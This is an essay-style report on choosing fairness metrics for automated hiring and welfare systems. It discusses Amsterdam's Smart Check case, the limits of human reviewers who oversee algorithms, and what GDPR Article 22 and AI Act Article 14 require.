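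Developers can also combine several metrics in one formula, with a weight for each. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) does this with health data. In its scenario, healthcare providers care about a measure of fairness between individuals, and public health officials care about one that compares overlapping groups, such as older women. With 90% of the weight on the providers' measure, the providers' measure scores 0.87 and the officials' scores 0.92. With 90% on the officials' measure, the scores are 0.72 and 0.95. Accuracy stays at about 85% throughout, so the paper describes the trade-off as less contentious. The providers may disagree, since moving the weight to the officials' measure lowers theirs by 0.15 and raises the other by only 0.03. The formula shows how the weights affect each measure, but somebody still has to set them.

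A language model could recommend a fairness metric and defend it well, but the employer would still be responsible for deciding to follow the recommendation. If the employer refuses to choose a metric, applicants are still subject to whatever gaps the uncorrected system produces.

### Who could do it

At present, developers usually choose the metric. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) describes how they do it. Researchers have proposed 109 fairness metrics, but AI experts favour popular ones that are easy to calculate, or reuse whatever their organisation used last time. They often apply the same metric to sex, age and race. To decide how much unfairness is acceptable, they tend to borrow the four-fifths rule or allow a gap of about ten percentage points. These habits don't justify interviewing one applicant rather than another, though they are understandable in a busy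 engineer.

| | Knowledge | Authority | Consistency | Openness to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know the metrics and their costs, but seldom the job | Only what the client gives them | High | Low, since applicants never deal with them |
| The organisation | Knows the job and its own records | Runs the process, but has its own interests in it | High if it writes the rule down | Depends on what it publishes |
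| Legislators | See many employers, but no single job closely | Strongest, because voters can remove them | High | Public, but slow |
| Affected people | Know what a wrong decision does to them | A claim to be heard, but no mandate to decide for everyone | Low until they agree on a rule | High if they meet in public |
| Individual reviewers | Know the file in front of them | Delegated by the organisation | Low | Low unless they record reasons |

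None of the five does well in every column, which is a reason to divide the work. Legislators can set limits. Developers should calculate what each option within those limits would do, and affected people should have a real chance to change the plan. The organisation should then choose, publish its choice and answer for it.

It is hard to decide who should speak for the people affected. A qualified member of A and a qualified member of B have opposing interests in the 72 interviews, so an employer that consults only one of them has already taken a side. Applicants also leave the process once the vacancy is filled, so an employer would probably have to ask past applicants, staff or a trade union to speak for the next thousand applicants.

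### Two recruiters with different ideas of fairness

Reviewers could also settle the trade-off as they go, but their knowledge of individual applicants would help them very little. A recruiter may notice that an applicant's career gap was spent caring for a parent, or that an unfamiliar certificate is a demanding one. Those facts help the recruiter judge whether the applicant can do the job, but they have very little bearing on whether group B should receive 40% of the interviews, which is a question about all 1,000 applicants.

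Suppose the employer lets the system fill 340 of its 380 places and leaves the last 40 to two recruiters. Each gets a pile of 50 borderline applications, 30 from A and 20 from B, and may choose 20. The two piles are alike in every respect, including the scores. The first recruiter believes in proportionate shares and takes the best 12 from A and the best 8 from B. The second takes the 20 applicants with the highest scores, 18 from A and 2 from B.

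| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| First recruiter | 12 of 30 | 8 of 20 |
| Second recruiter | 18 of 30 | 2 of 20 |
| Both together | 30 of 60 | 10 of 40 |

The fifth-best member of B in the first pile gets an interview, but her exact counterpart in the second pile does not. The fifteenth-best member of A gets an interview only in the second pile. Each recruiter has been consistent and could defend every decision, yet these applicants' chances depended on which recruiter reviewed them.

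The combined result is also not what either recruiter wanted. Proportionate shares would have given B 16 of the 40 places, and strict order of score would have given it 4. B got 10, so 25% of its borderline applicants got a place, compared with 50% of A's. Neither recruiter could have seen this from one pile.

Two recruiters who shared the same ideal could still struggle to apply it one file at a time. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) explain why with an example of two equally valuable goods to divide between two people, a and b. Someone who wants the worse-off person to do as well as possible will want each to receive one, so they cannot say who should get the first good without knowing who will get the second. If b will get the second, a should get the first, and if a will get the second, b should.

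Flanigan and Si show that the same problem can arise with proportional shares for groups and with equal treatment of people who differ only in their group. All three ideals concern a whole pattern of decisions, so a recruiter who holds one of them needs the running totals or a rule that somebody has already tested on the full list.

### Ways of asking people

To learn which rule people prefer, an organisation can interview them and match their answers to a metric, but the interviewer has to interpret those answers. An applicant who says "anyone with my experience should have the same chance" might mean conditional demographic parity or, if "experience" means the ability to do the job, equal opportunity. Luo and colleagues warn that this interpretation can add biases of its own.

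In WeBuildAI, a framework from 2019, people vote on pairs of cases instead. According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an early version helped 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, decide which of several hundred organisations should receive each food donation. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff saw two possible recipients at a time and chose which should get the food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and a model of each voter could then predict that person's answers about 90% of the time.

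*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes a system in which each voter's model ranks the possible recipients of each food donation, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose three voters rank X first, Y second and Z third, while two rank Y first, Z second and X third. X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2. Y wins, although most voters put X first. That may be a sensible compromise, but whoever chose the voting rule also influenced where the food went.

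Flanigan and Si's result is a problem for this method. A voter who wants every neighbourhood to get its share over the year cannot express that by comparing two food pantries in isolation. In the extreme case, where the other decisions could sway the answer equally in either direction, such a priority cannot be detected from the votes, however many questions the voter answers. Designers can reduce the problem by including what each pantry has recently received in the comparison. Flanigan and Si also object to forcing an answer when someone's values conflict. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

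Metric elicitation avoids much of this by asking people to compare whole systems. The employer might show a panel two shortlists. The current one has 300 people from A and 80 from B, of whom 304 are qualified. The other has equal selection rates, with 228 people from A and 152 from B, of whom about 250 are qualified. If the panel prefers the current list, the employer can offer a smaller change, such as moving 36 interviews from A to B, which would lose about 27 qualified people. From the panel's answers, the employer gradually learns how many qualified people it would give up for a more even list. However, panel members have to understand what the figures mean.

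Deliberative panels give people time to learn and argue. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a citizens' committee helped decide how to spend a public budget. The committee defined the kinds of impact it cared about, and these became parameters of the algorithm that selected projects. Afterwards, each participant received a receipt showing how their share of the budget had been spent.

After its discussion, a panel still has to make a decision. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) points out that a vote gives a clear result when the alternatives are clear, and normally counts everyone equally, but also gives power to the project manager. An employer that offers its panel only two metrics has already made most of the choice by ruling out the others.

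### What lay people chose

In two studies at the University of Glasgow, people without AI training chose fairness metrics. Both studies used records of 1,000 German loan applicants and a model that classified the applicants as good or bad credit risks.

In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people studied eight metrics and picked their top three. Nobody put demographic parity first. Seven chose conditional demographic parity, and the other favourites were two measures of individual fairness. One, consistency, measures whether similar applicants get the same result. The other, counterfactual fairness, measures whether the prediction changes when only an applicant's sex or age differs. No two people set the same limits on how much unfairness they would tolerate.

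The researchers then put the participants into three teams of six (one person did not turn up) and asked each team to agree unanimously. One team eliminated options by vote until it was split three to three. Another insisted on unanimity from the start, and its members only became more attached to their first choices. The third held a debate in which a few people did most of the talking. All three teams eventually combined conditional demographic parity with counterfactual fairness, though they disagreed about which should come first.

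The first team proposed using the group metric to check the system as a whole and the individual metric to reconsider any applicant who complained. But agreeing to use both metrics resolves little until someone decides what to do when improving one makes the other worse.

In the newer study, Luo and colleagues asked people to decide which characteristics deserved protection and how to measure fairness. Experts who use these records typically protect age, sex and foreign-worker status. The 26 participants whose answers the researchers analysed chose about six characteristics each, and 15 of them included whether the applicant had given a telephone number. One participant called using that detail "just nonsense". Twenty participants used different metrics for different characteristics. Again, nobody chose demographic parity, and counterfactual fairness was the most popular metric.

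They were also strict, and those who applied equalized odds to foreign workers accepted an average gap of only 3.2 percentage points. A gap that small is easy to ask for when nobody faces refused loans or lower accuracy as a result. It may also be too small to measure, because the test data covered only 200 applicants, and in a group of 50 a single changed decision moves the rate by two percentage points.

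The popularity of counterfactual fairness is more worrying. In the form used here, a system gets a perfect score if it doesn't use sex as an input, even if it relies on other details that reveal a person's sex. The bank that scored applicants only by postcode to keep out Black borrowers would pass this test for race. One participant in the earlier study partly recognized the problem, noticing that changing a protected characteristic made almost no difference to the predictions even though there was a clear gap between age groups.

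These results don't show that the public rejects demographic parity. The samples were small, fairly young and (in the second study) mostly university-educated, and people may think differently about jobs than about loans. Luo and colleagues also left out four of their 30 recruits, who cared about whether the model used relevant information on ability to repay and not about gaps in its results. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of outcome metrics, but a public panel could hardly exclude people for holding that view.

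### Spotting a bias without understanding it

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested whether 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers understood the metrics correctly, which neither of the studies above did. They built a dashboard called FairAware for a system that suggests job vacancies, and filled it with 10,000 invented candidates. They deliberately biased the data by age, sex and language fluency, so they could check the participants' answers.

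Participants picked a characteristic and named the group that fared worst on it. This was not a hard test, since the dashboard displayed a fairness score for each group. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, mostly by naming the characteristic instead of the group ("gender" instead of "women").

On questions about how the metrics and the overall score worked, the median result was 40% before people used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. A better result did not make someone more likely to find the disadvantaged group, but spending longer on the task did. HR employees did no better than job seekers. People already familiar with fairness metrics felt they understood the tool much better, but scored hardly any higher.

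People can tell which group a metric shows to be worst served without knowing what the number means. That may be enough to raise an alarm, but it is a poor basis for trading one metric against another. Verheyden and colleagues suggest a short comprehension check before a person's opinion counts towards a group decision. The check is a good way to find out what needs explaining again, but a bad way to decide whose opinion counts, because it could silence the people with most to lose, who may know what they object to even if they can't define an impact ratio.

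### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers review welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began to design Smart Check, a system to take over the initial review. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them and avoid bias. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the model with the city's help.

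Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations and did not use sex, nationality or age. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

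Being investigated without cause is a real harm, and after careful thought the city chose a fairness metric meant to spread that burden evenly across groups. This metric, the false positive share, is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which divides the same number by only those in the group who had done nothing to warrant investigation. Lighthouse Reports calculated both for the original model.

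| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared about 1.3 times as badly as Dutch applicants on the city's metric, and 1.7 times as badly among people with nothing to investigate. On the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse. Suppose the city had cut the non-Dutch figure on its metric to 13.7%, a perfect result. The table implies that about 34% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have been flagged, compared with 26% of their Dutch counterparts. The city's metric makes sense if the concern is the burden on a community, but an honest applicant would probably prefer the false positive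 rate.

Tests in 2022 also showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city then measured its caseworkers' errors too, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western nationals who had warranted investigation and non-Western nationals who had not, and less weight to everyone else. This almost closed the gap on the city's metric but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also made things worse for full-time parents, a group that the city had not checked and that the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

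### The council that said no

The people under scrutiny had some say through the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others that advised the city on welfare policy. Officials presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021 and dropped age and some other variables after it criticized the system. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists the council's reasons: discriminatory variables, a lack of democratic control, and too much intrusion into people's data to catch a few irregularities. The council estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

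The city went ahead with the project. Its manager later said there had been "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to approve. That may be true, but the council's argument about proportion was unemotional, and no choice of fairness metric could have addressed it. The elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, just before the pilot, after officials had worked on it for years.

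The pilot ran until August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one.

The account on the city's platform is milder: the model seemed to outperform the old method, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The bias finding, at least, is plausible, because a pilot of this size can prove little. Suppose, hypothetically, that half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. It would have wrongly flagged women about 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The sources also disagree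 about whether caseworkers judged the same applications in parallel, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped Smart Check because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

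### A considered metric and a failed system

Amsterdam gave better reasons for its metric than most organisations do, and the metric did not cause the project to fail. The failure was partly due to the training data. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so a cut-off that looked sensible in development was probably too low for real applicants. A higher cut-off could have fixed that, but Lighthouse Reports had no such simple explanation for the reversed bias. Results that are equal across groups in a test may not be equal for the next 1,600 applicants, who may differ from the people tested.

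The labels were also unreliable. The city admitted that deciding which past cases were "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgment, so every count of wrong flags depended on the opinions of the investigators whose work the model was supposed to improve.

Before choosing a metric, the city also had to decide whether to build the system at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, wondered why it did not build a system to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts similarly suggests that preventing fraud might be better than optimising its detection. Whoever has authority over the metric therefore also needs authority to reject the project. The Participation Council could get variables removed, but it could only advise on whether the system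 should exist.

Cancelling Smart Check sent applicants back to caseworkers whose bias Amsterdam had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept and called it "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process, then postponed it several times. In a draft letter to the city council, apparently from 2024, the city describes its existing safeguards: a second person checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. A second reader may well catch a mistake in one file. But the city discovered that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often only when it added up the results of many files, which neither safeguard does.

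## What should a human reviewer do, and what does the job require?

Amsterdam's remaining safeguard is a second person who checks each decision, and governments around the world rely on similar checks. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, manuals, court rulings and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from the research that people cannot reliably do what these policies require.

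Twenty of the policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. An agency can evade such a rule by having someone approve every result without reading it. Fourteen stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, but in most of the studies Green reviews, people overrule it at the wrong times. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word, though they suggest that reviewers should understand the system and consider all the relevant evidence. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

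Agencies often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of job "an impossible task".

### Who gets the blame

Green also worries about what happens when everyone believes the safeguard works. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's doubts still apply. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson and colleagues compare the phrase "human in the loop" with greenwashing, since suppliers can use it to make a product look safe without saying what the person does.

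The same arrangement lets an agency take credit for the software and blame its staff. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for precision, then answered critics by calling it only a second opinion. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

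Madeleine Clare Elish, whom the EDPS quotes in its 2025 report, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Green would not excuse operators altogether, but he would judge them by whether the agency should have been using the system at all and whether anyone could reasonably have overseen it.

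### Proof before use

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would have to show in writing that the use is not one that should be banned outright (as he thinks police facial recognition should be), that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgment. If the agency wanted people to oversee the algorithm, it would have to test whether they can, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

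Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take a more hopeful view of the research, calling the results mixed because people do sometimes catch a machine's errors and researchers are learning what helps. In one design they describe, the machine proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of containing the right one. A person chooses from the set unless it has only one answer, in which case the machine decides. This has made the joint decisions more accurate on some tasks.

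*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, adds evidence from real decisions. Without the algorithm, staff investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about other children. When staff could see the algorithm's score, the gap was smaller than this, and also smaller than the researchers' estimate for the algorithm alone.

Green's conclusion is broader than his argument supports. He defines human oversight as a person's judgment when the algorithm produces a particular result, which excludes someone who checks totals by group. Bainbridge's irony applies to second-guessing a prediction, but not to checking whether the software has misread a certificate.

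His worry that oversight makes bad systems acceptable is strongest where an agency could do without the system, as the police could do without facial recognition. An employer with 1,000 applicants for 380 interviews has to choose somehow, and unaided recruiters discriminate too. But his burden of proof would suit an employer well, since it could test its recruiters and the new software together on last year's applications before relying on either.

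### Four conditions and twelve assumptions

Sterz and colleagues give four conditions a reviewer must meet to reduce the risk of harm. The reviewer must have the power to make a relevant difference, know enough to tell when and how to act, have the self-control to choose an action and carry it out, and have intentions that fit the role. They leave open how much of each is enough, since that depends on the setting.

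On their account, power, knowledge and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. This gives a test for moral crumple zones, because a reviewer who lacked any of the three should not take the blame. The detective in Detroit could have investigated further, so some blame seems fair. But several people can be responsible for the same risk, including those who chose to use the system.

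The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight, and nine of them take one of these conditions for granted.

| Condition | What organisations wrongly assume |
|---|---|
| Power | Reviewers have the authority to decide; they have the means to override the system |
| Knowledge | Reviewers know what to do; explanations improve oversight; the system will work in the conditions its designers expected; it will hand over unusual cases |
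| Self-control | Reviewers are able to do the task; automation does not influence their judgment |
| Fitting intentions | Reviewers want what the role requires |

The other three concern the combination of person and machine: that the two work better together, that a decision is not automated if someone supervises it, and that oversight can make up for a faulty system.

Formal authority to override an algorithm is often not enough. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but they had too much work and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

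More information does not always help a reviewer. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and they chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. A recruiter likewise needs evidence that could contradict the system, such as the original certificate, more than a simple explanation of why the score is 0.8.

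A reviewer's self-control depends heavily on the job, not just on character. If the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, Sterz and colleagues count the oversight as ineffective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore stresses stimulating tasks and autonomy, which a recruiter reading 300 CVs a week lacks.

Targets can keep well-meaning reviewers from checking decisions properly. According to the EDPS, staff formally responsible for checking debt notices in Australia's Robodebt scheme worked under targets that rewarded volume, and many passed notices on without a proper review. Sterz and colleagues describe a subtler conflict in hiring, where a manager has to invite only the best candidates but is also supposed to correct unfairness. These duties clash if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper. An employer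 can avoid this by giving the fairness checks to someone who does not have to fill the vacancy.

### Five jobs for the employer's reviewers

AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) lists eight purposes that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price identified for a human in the loop. They include correcting errors and slowing the system down, but also taking legal responsibility, signalling that some regulation has happened and preserving human jobs. Someone who is there only to take responsibility is a deliberate "crumple zone", placed to absorb the blame when the system fails.

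A human reviewer can usefully do five jobs. The times below are rough assumptions: three minutes to read a file, 15 to consider an exception and 30 to hear an appeal.

| Job | What the reviewer must see | Time | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | CV and certificates beside the system's record of them | 50 hours for 1,000 files | Share of known errors found |
| Making exceptions | The whole application and the reason for the rule | 5 hours for 20 cases | How often a second reviewer independently agrees |
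| Hearing appeals | The applicant's objection, the file and the grounds for rejection | 10 hours for 20 appeals | Share of rulings that a second check upholds, by group |
| Checking totals | Every score, decision and later change, by group | About 2 hours a round | Time from the appearance of a gap to an explanation |
| Stopping the system | Faults, complaints and totals, with limits agreed beforehand | Minutes, then 50 hours to read the files by hand | Time from a simulated fault to a halt |

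An employer that cannot spare 50 hours to check facts may want software to choose which files a person reads. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a monitor that alerts users to outputs that may be unfair. Such a monitor saves time, but the reviewer depends on a second system, and nobody reads the files it fails to flag.

For exceptions, the EDPS describes two ways to use a second reviewer. The second reviewer can check the first one's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answer. Deciding separately is better here because the first answer cannot influence the second. It also shows how often two people would make the same exception.

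Appeals are harder to evaluate. Green objects that they rely on the injured person to ask for help, which many people do not know how to do. An employer should therefore record who appeals as well as who wins, and should not rely on whether applicants like the arrangement. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people to rate ways in which a city might detect illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated a person working with an algorithm as more able and more benevolent than an algorithm alone, although two earlier studies had found no clear difference in how fair people thought such arrangements were. But participants were rating a description, so they might have given the same ratings to a reviewer who approved everything without reading it.

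Checking totals should include the reviewers' own changes, and Green suggests tracking overrides for racial disparities.

The employer should name a person with real authority to stop the system, since no one else can. When Gaube and colleagues tested a template for documenting oversight by applying it to a hiring system, they found that two people were formally in charge and that each might leave the oversight to the other. The person named also needs a fallback. If stopping the software leaves one recruiter with 50 hours of reading and no extra time to do it, probably no one will stop it.

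### Reading the rejected files

A reviewer who reads all 380 shortlisted applications spends 19 hours and finds none of the 76 qualified people the system rejected. Reading the 620 rejected files as well would take another 31 hours.

A random sample of 62 rejected files takes about three hours to review and should contain seven or eight qualified people. About 95% of such samples would contain between 3 and 12, so the employer might estimate anywhere from 30 to 120 wrongly rejected people when the true number is 76. One sample can show that there is a problem, but the employer needs several to measure it well.

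The sample is even less informative about group B, which has only 16 of the 76. It has an 18% chance of containing none of them. To learn how the system treats qualified members of B, the employer has to read more of B's files.

A reviewer could start with the rejected applicants who scored highest. If the scores are accurate and the system gave every rejected member of A 0.2 and every rejected member of B 0.05, as in the earlier example, the top 62 would contain about 12 qualified people, all from A. This approach would find more qualified people per hour, but it would not help B or show how many qualified people the system rejects overall.

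The EDPS warns that reviewers see sampled decisions only after those decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors nobody notices. The employer can avoid the delay by reviewing the sample before it sends any rejections, but about 68 qualified people would still be outside the sample.

These figures also depend on the recruiter always judging correctly who is qualified. Suppose the recruiter accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified ones. The recruiter would then pick about six qualified people and 11 unqualified ones from the 62 files. If the employer took those 17 picks at face value, it would conclude that the system had wrongly rejected 170 people. The employer can correct for this only if it knows how often the recruiter is wrong.

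### Testing the reviewer

Planted cases can supply that information. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends planting cases to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. An employer could test reviewers' fact-checking with files in which the system's record contradicts the certificate, and their judgments of ability with old applications from people who have since done the job well or badly.

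If those tests show that the recruiter accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people, the employer can work backwards from the sample:

share accepted = 0.2 + 0.6 × share truly qualified

The recruiter accepted 17 of 62, or 27%, so about 12% of the rejected applicants, or roughly 76 people, are qualified. In practice the correction is less precise, because estimating the recruiter's error rates takes many planted files. A reviewer who catches eight errors out of ten might have a true success rate anywhere between 44% and 97%. Planted cases also test only for the mistakes somebody thought to plant.

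### Judging before seeing the score

Sterz and colleagues explain that someone who sees a high risk score tends to notice the facts in a file that fit it. Asking reviewers to make up their own minds before seeing the score seems to reduce this effect, although they then like the system less. Despite his doubts, Green considers this one of the more promising ideas.

Hiding the score in a ranking is not enough, because a file's place in the list reveals it. Similarly, a recruiter who knows that all 62 files come from the reject pile knows that the system scored them low. The employer could add 38 shortlisted files, a tenth of the shortlist, and shuffle all 100, which would take five hours to read. The shortlisted files should include seven or eight unqualified people, so the exercise would test for both kinds of mistake. After recording a verdict, the recruiter could see the system's decision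 and revise the verdict. The employer would then learn how often the system's decisions change recruiters' verdicts, and whether those changes are correct.

### Explaining departures

Many agencies require reviewers to give reasons when they overrule the system. Sterz and colleagues expect people who must explain themselves to pay more attention, but warn that if only overrides require a report, an unsure reviewer can save trouble by agreeing. The employer can remove this incentive by also asking for reasons for a random selection of the cases where the reviewer agreed.

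An agency should not set a target for how often reviewers override an algorithm. Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) questions whether officers were using their own judgment, given this figure, but the figure alone cannot show whether they should have disagreed more often. Green says that if an agency trusts an algorithm only when people frequently overrule it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

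### Training in moral judgment

Training that shows reviewers examples of the system's failures can reduce automation bias, according to the EDPS. But a recruiter who knows how the software fails still has to judge whether an applicant's illness justifies an exception. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried to train this kind of judgment in groups of 13 company employees, 20 researchers and 15 students. Each person thought about an AI application alone, wrote down the recommendation they considered most important, and read it aloud while the others took notes without commenting. In the company, small groups then agreed on a shortlist of recommendations.

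The sessions lasted from 90 minutes to four hours. The employees discussed an assistant that their company was building, and rated the exercise and its recommendations 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness. The company used the results in developing the assistant. The researchers discussed a fictional tutoring system and tended to use stock phrases such as "human in the loop", which suggests that the exercise works better when people have a stake in the case.

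Crafa and Scantamburlo collected opinions about the sessions but did not test whether anyone made better decisions afterwards. The format seems better suited to writing the rules for exceptions than to deciding a single case in 15 minutes. An employer could test whether such training helps by giving its recruiters borderline cases before and after it, and checking whether they agree more often and give better reasons.

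## What does the law require of human review?

Legislators have tried to distinguish real human review from rubber-stamping, but they disagree about the most common case, in which a recruiter sees a ranked list and then decides. In California, having a competent recruiter make the decision can exempt the employer from the rules on automated decisions altogether. In Colorado, the employer must still prove that the list did not determine the outcome.

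### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. An institution may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the result.

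Most disputes concern the word "solely". Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token human involvement is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The authorities also accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need full automation to produce a shortlist. The employer with 1,000 applicants could hardly argue that, since one recruiter could read every file in 50 hours. If the recruiter reads only the 380 shortlisted files, the software alone has rejected the other 620 people, and Article 22 protects them.

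In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 of the GDPR to some scores that a human decision-maker sees before deciding. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for the probability that someone will repay. A person who had been refused a loan asked how the agency had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that if only the lender's choice counted as a decision, the agency would owe people no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

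This test considers how much the score influenced the decision, regardless of who formally made it. It could also apply to hiring vendors, because employers in the pymetrics records typically rejected anyone the vendor's model did not recommend, much as the German lenders rejected applicants with low scores. But the Court set no threshold for "strongly", so it is unclear how often a recruiter must depart from a list to fall outside the ruling.

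In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A firm could rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a person could have made it. The 2016 wording stands unless the European Parliament and the Council pass the change. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so the argument about what counts as human involvement would continue either way.

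Some decisions are poorly suited to software, even with a human check. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests that algorithms become less appropriate the more a responsible decision depends on human insight, experience or intuition. It also acknowledges that people do not always decide better or more transparently than algorithms.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it is used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness, admit students or allocate public benefits, even when a human reviews its output. The Act exempts some minor tools, such as those that only prepare files, but never tools that profile people. A system that ranks applicants on their records therefore remains high-risk, however carefully a recruiter reads the list.

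Article 14 contains the requirements for human oversight.

| Clause | Requirement | What it could mean for a hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | The screen shows the evidence as well as the score |
| 2 | Oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The overseer looks for discrimination, not just weak candidates |
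| 3 | Measures fit the risk; the provider builds them in or specifies them for the user | The vendor blocks bulk rejections, or tells the employer to sample rejected files |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's limits and detect faults | They know that it misreads foreign certificates |
| 4(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | They receive training on it |
| 4(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | They know that 0.80 and 0.79 are practically a tie |
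| 4(d) | They can disregard or reverse the output | They can shortlist someone the system rejected |
| 4(e) | They can stop the system safely | They can halt the rejections before anyone receives one |
| 5 | Two people separately confirm a match | Nothing, because this covers only remote biometric identification |

Most of these duties fall on the vendor, who has to make oversight possible. A separate article requires the employer to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of this guarantees that anyone will catch a mistake. Clause 4(b) is especially weak, because when Gaudeul and colleagues warned professionals about a discriminatory model, the professionals followed it as readily as the fair one.

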